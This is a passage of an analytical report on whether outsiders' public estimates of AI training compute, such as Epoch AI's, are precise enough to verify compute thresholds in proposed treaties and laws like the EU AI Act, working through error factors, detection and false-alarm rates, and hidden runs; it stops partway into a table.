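# Are open-source estimates of AI compute accurate enough to verify treaty thresholds?

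## Compute thresholds and how outsiders estimate compute

A compute threshold triggers a rule when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to build an AI model, or when a facility holds more than a set amount of computing hardware. The European Union, California and South Korea have laws in force that use compute thresholds. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would go further and forbid training above a threshold, but no treaty yet sets one.

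Inspectors with access to chips and records could check whether developers respect a compute threshold. Until states agree to let inspectors in, researchers have to check using published papers, company accounts, satellite images and test scores. Their results are called open-source estimates in the sense used by intelligence analysts, meaning that they rely only on public information, and the term has nothing to do with open-source software. Whether such estimates could be used to verify compliance with a treaty depends on how large their errors are and how far a violator would exceed the threshold.

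### What training compute is and why rules count it

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

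Regulators use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are much harder to measure and which nobody knows until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using compute. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to predict text better, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Developers can calculate the compute of a planned training run before it starts. Because compute is expensive, a threshold tends to affect only the richest developers. Third parties, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can in principle check the figure without seeing how the model works.

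Erben and colleagues concede in the same study that compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable over time. Developers also now follow pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, with further phases such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. These later phases can add considerable skill with modest compute. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In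 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) disputed its fitness as the basis for a limit.

### Totals, speeds and chip counts

Limits on computing come in three forms. A rule can cap the total operations in a training run (FLOP), the speed at which a site can compute (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s), or the number of chips that someone holds.

People confuse totals with speeds easily, since the abbreviations differ by one stroke. In the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for example, Korea's line of 10^26 operations appears as a speed per second. The mistake is not a small one. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, performs at its peak about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A machine capable of 10^26 FLOP/s would need a hundred billion of them. (To add up chips of different kinds,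 analysts convert each into H100-equivalents, or H100e, according to its computing power.)

The information an outsider needs depends on what the treaty limits. For a limit on the number of chips, a chip count is enough. For a limit on computing speed, the outsider also needs to know the type of chip. For a limit on the total compute of a training run, the outsider needs both, plus the length of the run, the share of the site used for it, and how heavily the chips were used, and each of these adds error. However, a training run often ends in a public product, which leaves evidence, while chips in an unmarked building may leave very little.

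Two limits in the same agreement can also differ greatly in strictness. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. If the second limit refers to peak speed, it allows a cluster of about 10,000 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, that cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer confined to it would be constrained by the speed limit long before reaching the limit on total compute.

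Export law also limits capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the United States has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule is based on the computing power a data centre supplies, regardless of what its customers train with it.

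### Where the proposals and the laws draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement. Four focus on verification methods and don't specify a threshold. The other four name thresholds, which the study sorts into strict ones, above which the activity is forbidden, and regulated ones, above which it must be licensed or monitored. The table lists these thresholds alongside those in the laws.

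| Proposal or law | Status | Forbidden above | Licence, monitoring or other duties above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft superintelligence treaty | Proposal (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Proposal (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | Proposal (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
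| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Proposal (2025) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |
| European Union, AI Act | In force | Nothing | 10^25 FLOP |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nothing | 10^26 operations |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force, most fines deferred | Nothing | 10^26 FLOP, with other criteria |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nothing | 10^26 operations |

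The highest compute total in the proposals is 100,000 times the lowest, which comes from the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The draft's figures are far below the compute of the leading models, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities. Monitoring under the draft would start at 16 H100s, which fit into two ordinary servers.

The laws are milder and do not ban any model for its size. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. A wrong estimate might prompt only a regulator's letter under such a law, but it might lead one state to accuse another of a violation under a treaty that bans the same activity.

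California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of the models it covers every year from 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model meets that definition.

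South Korea combines a compute threshold with two other conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists all three: training with 10^26 operations or more, the use of cutting-edge technology, and a likely wide and significant effect on fundamental rights. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the responsible ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. New York's threshold is the same as California's, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

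### Estimating a training run from outside

Developers sometimes publish the total compute they used. When they don't, outsiders usually follow *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's documentation for its public database of AI models. It describes two main methods and a fallback.

Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. For language models the count reduces to a short formula:

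training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a token that the model processes twice counts twice. The six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

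*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, describes a model with about 213 million parameters. It processed 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 training steps, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which the computer reads without multiplying. Without them the formula gives about 6.8 × 10^18. So even with every detail public, careless use of the formula overestimates this model's compute by more than a third. The formula is more accurate for very large models, where lookup tables hold a tiny share of the parameters.

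By the same formula, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the current European threshold but below the Californian one.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. A developer may publish the total number of parameters but not the active number. The formula also misses later training phases if the outsider knows only the pretraining data. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the model R1 on post-training. An outsider who counted only the pretraining of such a model would have to add 25% to that figure to get the total.

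When the outsider knows more about the hardware than about the model, the calculation runs through the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%.

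Epoch AI's own example is ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI reported that its large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or of any equivalent combination. It did not report the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 reaches 125 × 10^12 operations a second. It also assumed a utilisation of 0.3. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the product is

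2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

If Epoch AI had assumed a utilisation of 0.5, which is also within its typical range, its estimate for ImageGPT would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10^22 FLOP, lies between that figure and Epoch AI's actual estimate. Even for a well-documented model like ImageGPT, the choice of an ordinary utilisation value can determine whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

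For closed models, the outsider may also have to guess which chips were used. Epoch AI sometimes infers the type from the company and the year, assuming, for example, that Google used its own current-generation chips. The number of chips and the length of the run may come from news reports or from what is known about a company's data centres. An outsider who can apply both formulas can check one result against the other, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to report both for that reason.

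When the public knows neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates its compute from test scores. It collects models with known training compute and their results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. It checks the fit against results it held back, and combines the estimate with whatever it knows about the developer's hardware.

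Estimating compute from benchmark scores gives too high a figure when a developer has better algorithms or data, because that developer gets a higher score from the same compute. To limit this error in its estimates for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models that were about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. Such a calibration soon goes out of date, and updating it requires developers who still publish their compute. The method also requires a model that outsiders can test, and a developer who trained one in breach of a treaty would have good reason not to release it.

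### How far off the estimates may be

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval. Because each estimate is a product of uncertain quantities, the interval can be expressed as an error factor, k. There is a 90% probability that the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k.

| Grade | Error factor k | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP |
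|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the total, or every detail except utilisation | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 | Hardware and training time are themselves estimates | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group had to rely on second-hand reports about the chips and how long training took. The uncertainty in the last row makes it hard to verify compliance with a threshold, because a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP could describe a model well below the European threshold or one well above the highest cap in any of the proposals.

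The error often quoted for outside estimates of compute, a factor of two or three, applies to well-documented models, not closed ones. The developers whom a treaty would most need to watch are unlikely to document their models well. The European Union allows even developers, who hold all the records, a margin of 30% when they count their own compute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to the figures in Erben and colleagues. At that pace, an error of a factor of three equals about nine months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 equals more than two years.

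The grades are themselves uncertain, because Epoch AI bases them on careful judgements about which inputs it had to assume and how far off each could be, not on a record of past errors. Each grade covers a model's parameters and training data as well as its compute, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute estimate may be better than the grade suggests.

A monitor has to choose an alarm line, the estimated value above which it will declare a suspected violation. A cautious monitor might set this line at several times the legal limit. Wherever the line is, estimation error can lead the monitor to miss a violator whose estimate comes out low or accuse a compliant developer whose estimate comes out high. The detection probability is the chance that a real violation sets off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that a compliant party sets it off. Raising the alarm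 line lowers both, so the monitor makes fewer false accusations but misses more violations.

The kind of error also matters. Random error pushes some estimates up and others down. For example, one developer's chips may run a little better than the monitor assumed and another's a little worse, but over many estimates the differences largely cancel. Bias pushes all estimates of one kind in the same direction. If a monitor assumes 40% utilisation for every developer and the true figure across the industry is 30%, every estimate based on that assumption is a third too high, and so is the average of a hundred of them.

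## What an error factor means for detection and false alarms

A monitor that knows the error factor of its estimates can calculate how often it will accuse compliant developers and how often it will miss violators. The probabilities and alarm counts below are this report's own calculations, with inputs and comparisons from the works cited alongside them.

### From an error factor to an alarm line

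Because the errors in a compute estimate multiply, an estimate of twice the truth and one of half the truth are equally wrong, and logarithms treat them that way. Assume, then, that the logarithm of the estimate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the logarithm of the true value. On a bell curve 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, and the error factor k covers the same 90%. The standard deviation σ is therefore

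σ = log10(k) / 1.645

For k = 3, σ is 0.29, or a factor of 1.95, so roughly two-thirds of such estimates are within a factor of two of the true value.

If a developer's training run is exactly at the threshold T, the largest the rules allow, 5% of estimates will be too high by more than a factor of k. Another 5% will be too low by more than a factor of k, but these cannot cause a false alarm. A monitor that sets its alarm line at k × T will therefore falsely accuse this developer 5% of the time.

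A violator escapes when the estimate of its run falls below the alarm line, k × T. For the monitor to catch it with 95% probability, the run must be large enough that an estimate k times too low still reaches that line, which means a run of k² times the threshold.

| Error factor k | Alarm line for 5% false alarms | Run caught with 95% probability (k²) | Chance of catching a run at 2 × T | Chance of catching a run at 10 × T |
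|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 × T | 1.7 × T | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × T | 2.25 × T | 88% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2 × T | 4 × T | 50% | over 99% |
| 3 | 3 × T | 9 × T | 27% | 96% |
| 10 | 10 × T | 100 × T | 12.5% | 50% |
| 31 | 31 × T | about 960 × T | 9% | 29% |

The error factor applies twice, once to avoid accusing compliant developers and once to ensure that violators are caught, so errors that sound modest have large effects. If a treaty capped training at 10^26 FLOP and the monitor's estimates had an error factor of 10, the monitor would reliably catch only runs of 10^28 FLOP or more. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of that amount. With an error factor of 3, the smallest run the monitor could reliably catch would be 9 × 10^26 FLOP, still nearly double Grok 4's.

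k describes the range of true values that are likely for a given estimate, but the calculation here requires the range of estimates that are likely for a given true value. The two agree only if the monitor has no other reason to expect a large run or a small one. In practice, small training runs far outnumber large ones, so a very high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate than k alone would suggest.

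Epoch AI tested one method, estimating compute from benchmark scores, on held-out models whose compute it knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The seven pairs of estimated and known figures Epoch lists imply an error factor of about 4, so a monitor using this method could be confident of catching a run only if the run used at least 16 times the threshold. The sample is small, and four of the seven pairs come from one model family, Meta's Llama 3.

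### Moving the alarm line

A violator may gain all it wants from a run at twice the threshold. The chance of catching a run of size R × T, when the alarm line is at a × T, is

detection probability = Φ( log10(R / a) / σ )

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. With k = 3, R = 2 and a = 3, the logarithm of 2/3 is −0.176, which is 0.61 standard deviations below the centre, and Φ is 0.27. Setting R = 1 gives the false-alarm rate for a developer exactly at the threshold. The monitor can lower its alarm line to catch more violators, and the next table, again for k = 3, shows the cost.

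| Alarm line | False-alarm rate at the threshold | Chance of catching a run at 2 × T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 × T | 73% | 95% |
| 1 × T | 50% | 85% |
| 1.5 × T | 27% | 67% |
| 2 × T | 15% | 50% |
| 3 × T | 5% | 27% |
| 4.7 × T | 1% | 10% |

A monitor that treated every estimate above the limit as a violation would catch 85% of runs at twice the limit, but it would also falsely accuse half of the developers who legally trained right up to the limit. To catch 95% of runs at twice the limit, it would have to flag some estimates below the limit, and it would falsely accuse nearly three-quarters of the developers at the limit.

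Under these assumptions, a single cut-off gives the best detection probability available at each false-alarm rate, by a standard theorem of statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To improve both rates at once, the monitor therefore needs better evidence rather than a more sophisticated decision rule. It can also make false alarms less harmful, for instance by using an alarm only to request an inspection, and then set a lower cut-off.

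Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for setting detection and false-alarm rates together. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group called SAGSI gave the International Atomic Energy Agency numerical goals in 1977 for detection probability, false-alarm probability, quantity of material and time to detection. The group described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements.

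The 5% and 95% used here are choices too. A government can use statistics to estimate how often a given alarm line will miss violations or raise false alarms, but not to decide how many missed violations to accept. An article in War on the Rocks makes this point about the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides proposed different numbers of inspections, and each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests.

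Equipment on site can do far better than estimates from outside. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm training produces in a data centre's power draw. In simulations with a meter taking at least two readings a second and an operator who did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. An outside monitor with k = 3 could match those two rates only for runs about 15 times the threshold. The comparison somewhat favours the meter, because detecting whether a cluster is training a model is easier than estimating how much compute the run used.

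### When almost everyone complies

Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, false alarms can outnumber true ones, because a treaty that works has many compliant developers for each violator. Suppose 50 compliant runs are at the threshold and one violator has trained at twice the threshold. With k = 3 and the alarm line at 3 × T, the monitor should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms and 0.27 true ones, so only about one alarm in ten would point to the violator.

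If the errors are independent, the monitor has a 92% chance of accusing at least one compliant developer. Its chance of catching the violator is still 27%. A government that received such an alarm would have good reason to doubt it, and an accused developer could cite the same figures in its defence.

Better estimates catch more violators, but most alarms are still false. With k = 2, the expected number of true alarms rises to 0.5, and one alarm in six is true. Even a monitor that caught every violator would produce 2.5 false alarms for each true one if its false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. Raising the alarm line to 4.7 × T cuts the expected false alarms to 0.5, but it also cuts the true ones to 0.1, so the monitor misses nine violators in ten and most of its alarms are still false.

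These results depend on there being 50 compliant runs at the threshold. If there were only ten, the monitor would expect 0.5 false alarms, and about one alarm in three would be genuine.

### How many models are near the thresholds

For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 50 is about the right number of models near the threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at or above that level, and another 22 that it believed were below but could not confidently rule out. If a treaty had capped training at 10^25 FLOP, and the developers of the 33 larger models had trained up to the cap instead, about 55 models would have been near it. The number has presumably grown since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published in April by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25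 FLOP in the following months.

The picture at 10^26 FLOP is less clear, because the main forecast seems to have expected models to cross that threshold sooner than they have. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run of each future year from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training runs. It then assumes that the other models will be distributed below that run in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. The table gives its cumulative projections for 10^26, counting from the first such model, Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

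| Start of year | Median projection | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | not given |
| 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | not given |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

On the median path, developers would release about 50 models above 10^26 in 2027, so a monitor that judged each new model once would face something like the 50-run example every year.

Later counts are lower. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only two models with estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may actually fall below the threshold, since Epoch AI thought its true value probably lay between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The list came too early to show whether there would be ten such models by the end of the year, but the largest training runs have also been smaller than forecast. The forecast was for models above 10^27 to appear about a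 year after the first ones above 10^26, which would have been early 2026. In September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still only half that size.

One explanation is that developers changed their approach. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. Companies had found that they could get similar gains more cheaply by training existing models to reason. They were also short of chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected no new pretraining run of that size until 2027. If that is right, the forecast was about a year early, and the large number of models above 10^26 FLOP is still to come.

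Another explanation is that outsiders can no longer estimate the compute of some large training runs. Epoch AI could not estimate it for eight of the 33 models on its list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it notes that leading developers now publish fewer details of their training. The count of models above a threshold is itself an open-source estimate, and it fails in the same cases as estimates for individual models.

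Fifty therefore looks realistic for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but too high, on present evidence, for 10^26 and too low for much lower thresholds. By mid-2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast extrapolates only from notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) with a compute estimate. Only 84 of the 324 qualified, so the forecast could miss three-quarters or more of the models at that level. The number also depends on counting rules. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A treaty that counted them separately would give the monitor more runs to judge, and so more chances to be wrong.

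### Developers who stay below the threshold

The base-rate example overstates false alarms because it puts every compliant developer exactly at the threshold, when most would probably leave a margin. Suppose the 50 compliant runs were at half the threshold. With k = 3 and the alarm line still at 3 × T, a run would trigger a false alarm only if the monitor's estimate were at least six times too high, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The expected number of false alarms would fall from 2.5 to about 0.2, and an alarm would be more likely to be right than wrong.

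Alternatively, the monitor could use the margin to lower its alarm line. If every compliant developer stays at or below T/m, a line of k × T/m holds false alarms to 5%, and the monitor reliably catches runs of k² × T/m. With k = 3 and m = 2, the chance of catching a run at twice the threshold rises from 27% to 67%. A treaty could encourage developers to keep this margin by telling them that the monitor will question them about any estimate above a stated level. They would be less willing to keep the margin if the cap were far below what they would otherwise train, because every developer would then have a reason to go right up to it.

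### What averaging can and cannot fix

A monitor can also combine several estimates of the same run. If n estimates have independent errors and the same error factor, averaging their logarithms divides σ by the square root of n. Four independent estimates with k = 3 are together as accurate as one with k = 1.7, so the monitor can reliably catch runs at three times the threshold instead of nine. Repeated power-meter readings help in a similar way. The most effective evasion that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day their method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

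However, independent estimates are hard to obtain. Two analysts who both assume 40% utilisation, or rely on the same leaked chip count, will share any error in that figure. If half the variance of an estimate with k = 3 comes from shared assumptions, averaging cannot bring the error factor below about 2.2. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests had a shared error of this kind for years, and averaging over more explosions did not remove it. Epoch AI's seven benchmark comparisons may have one too, since five of the estimates were too high, but with so few comparisons this could be chance.

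Unrecognised bias does the most damage when a monitor thinks its estimates are precise. The utilisation assumption of the monitor described earlier makes every estimate a third too high. If the monitor uses k = 3, this bias raises its false-alarm rate for developers at the threshold from 5% to 11%. If it believes its error factor is 1.3 and sets its alarm line accordingly, the bias raises the rate to 56%, and it would accuse 28 of the 50 compliant developers. A low error factor is therefore of little use unless someone has checked the estimates against known values.

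### Runs that nobody notices

Everything so far assumes that the monitor has a run to estimate. A developer who breaks a treaty may never announce the model, and then there is no estimate to compare with an alarm line. The full calculation has two steps:

overall detection = chance of noticing the run × chance of classifying it correctly

If the monitor has a 50% chance of noticing a run at twice the threshold, and k = 3, overall detection falls from 27% to about 14%. If it notices only one such run in ten, even perfect estimates would catch just one in ten. Secrecy doesn't reduce false alarms, because compliant developers release their models and the monitor therefore assesses all of their runs. In the example with 50 compliant runs, a 50% chance of noticing violations would halve the number of true alarms but leave the expected number of false alarms at 2.5.

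To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These searches would miss an unreleased model. Even public models are released some time after training ends, so a monitor relying on releases could establish a violation only when it was too late to stop it.

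Monitors can also look for a hidden run by tracking chips and buildings, but this works only if the run is large compared with the total computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a small fraction of the world's AI compute could fall within the margin of error of the verification methods. For example, a monitor that knows a country's total computing power to within 30% cannot tell from the total whether a tenth of it is hidden. As the world's stock of chips grows, a run at a fixed threshold uses a smaller share of that stock and becomes easier to hide.

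Nuclear inspectors began to treat detection as a separate problem from measurement after they failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s. Accurate measurements at declared sites could not reveal a programme housed elsewhere. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency then widened its attention to activities outside declared sites.

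## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP line

Hidden training runs are a minor problem for the European Union's AI Act, because the Act covers models that developers place on the European market, where outsiders can test them. The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also low enough that dozens of models lie near it. In 2025 Epoch AI classified those models as above or below the threshold without seeing any developer's records. Its list is the best available test of whether outsiders can check a legal compute threshold.

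### What crossing the threshold triggers

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), this duty can arise before training begins. Developers reserve chips for a large run well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training and to notify if the estimate passes the threshold. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the compute they actually use. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the developer arrived at it.

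The EU presumes that a model above the threshold matches the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer can contest this presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model performs worse than the leading ones, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must show it a draft decision and hear its reply.

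If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the developer. It can also classify a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The power to fine began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance. Nearly all the models that Epoch AI sorted are in this group.

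### The Commission's 30% margin

Developers may estimate their compute by any method, provided they judge the result to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin describes how accurate the developer's estimate must be, and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP believes that the true figure lies between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, so it may honestly report a total below the threshold for a model that is above it. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission does not specify how often the true value may fall outside the margin.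 If that happens one time in ten, the margin corresponds to an error factor of roughly 1.3.

The European Commission appears not to have revised this wording. In May 2026 its web page for the guidelines was still dated July 2025. Mayer Brown gives two other dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes no change to the 30% margin or the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

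A developer with its own records should be able to meet the 30% margin. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula based on parameters and tokens with a detailed count that accounted for long training texts. The results were 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. Estimates from hardware and from parameters agree less well, and can differ by a factor of two when someone has to guess part of the information.

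Deciding which compute to count may cause more problems than measuring it. The European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and training a larger model from which the new one learned. Erben and colleagues had recommended excluding the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data.

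An outsider usually sees none of this work, and leaving it out always biases the estimate downward. Epoch AI also records the compute for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, separately from its main figure. Suppose an outsider correctly estimates a model's pretraining at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer used another quarter of that amount on later training and synthetic data. The total under the guidelines is then 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while the outsider's estimate is below it.

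### How Epoch AI sorted the models

Epoch AI first reviewed all recent releases from the developers with enough hardware to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organisations in its database. To find models from lesser-known developers, it searched public leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese models it used a slightly lower cutoff, based on the scores of models known to be just under the threshold.

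Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Movie Gen, a Meta model whose reported compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had ample hardware, so Epoch AI placed both models above the threshold. It could not rule out that two other strong video models, Kling and Seedance, also exceeded it.

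The mid-2025 count found 33 models above the threshold and 22 probably below it, and no later count of the same kind seems to have replaced it. Projections are a poor substitute because they are so uncertain. Erben and colleagues give a range of 25 to 2,007 models for the period from August 2025 to August 2026.

Epoch AI attached a label to each of the 33 according to the quality of its evidence.

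| Label | Models | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | A reported total, the model's size and data, or the hardware and training time |
| Low-precision | 14 | Benchmark scores, training costs or second-hand reports |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources; eight have no compute figure |

Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 14 have estimates no more than three times the threshold, and 23 have estimates within a factor of ten of it. If the error factor is 3 for high-precision estimates, 10 for low-precision ones and 31 for speculative ones, about 19 of the 25 models are above the threshold and six are below, but nobody can tell which six from the estimates alone. Some of the 22 models in the other group are presumably above the threshold too, so the total may be nearly right even though many individual classifications are wrong.

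The estimates also depend on one another. Inflection AI reported that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. But Inflection AI had reported 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and listed it as above the threshold. An error in the GPT-4 estimate would affect the estimate for any model that analysts measure against it.

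There is similar uncertainty at the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. In July 2025 the technology news site The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might be above it. The uncertain models make up about two-fifths of the total, as they do at 10^25 FLOP.

### The test on models with known compute

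For seven of the 33 models, the compute figure comes mainly from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method, usually by leaving out one model at a time, but it also left out Meta's whole Llama 3 family at once to see how well the method worked when a developer was missing from the data.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
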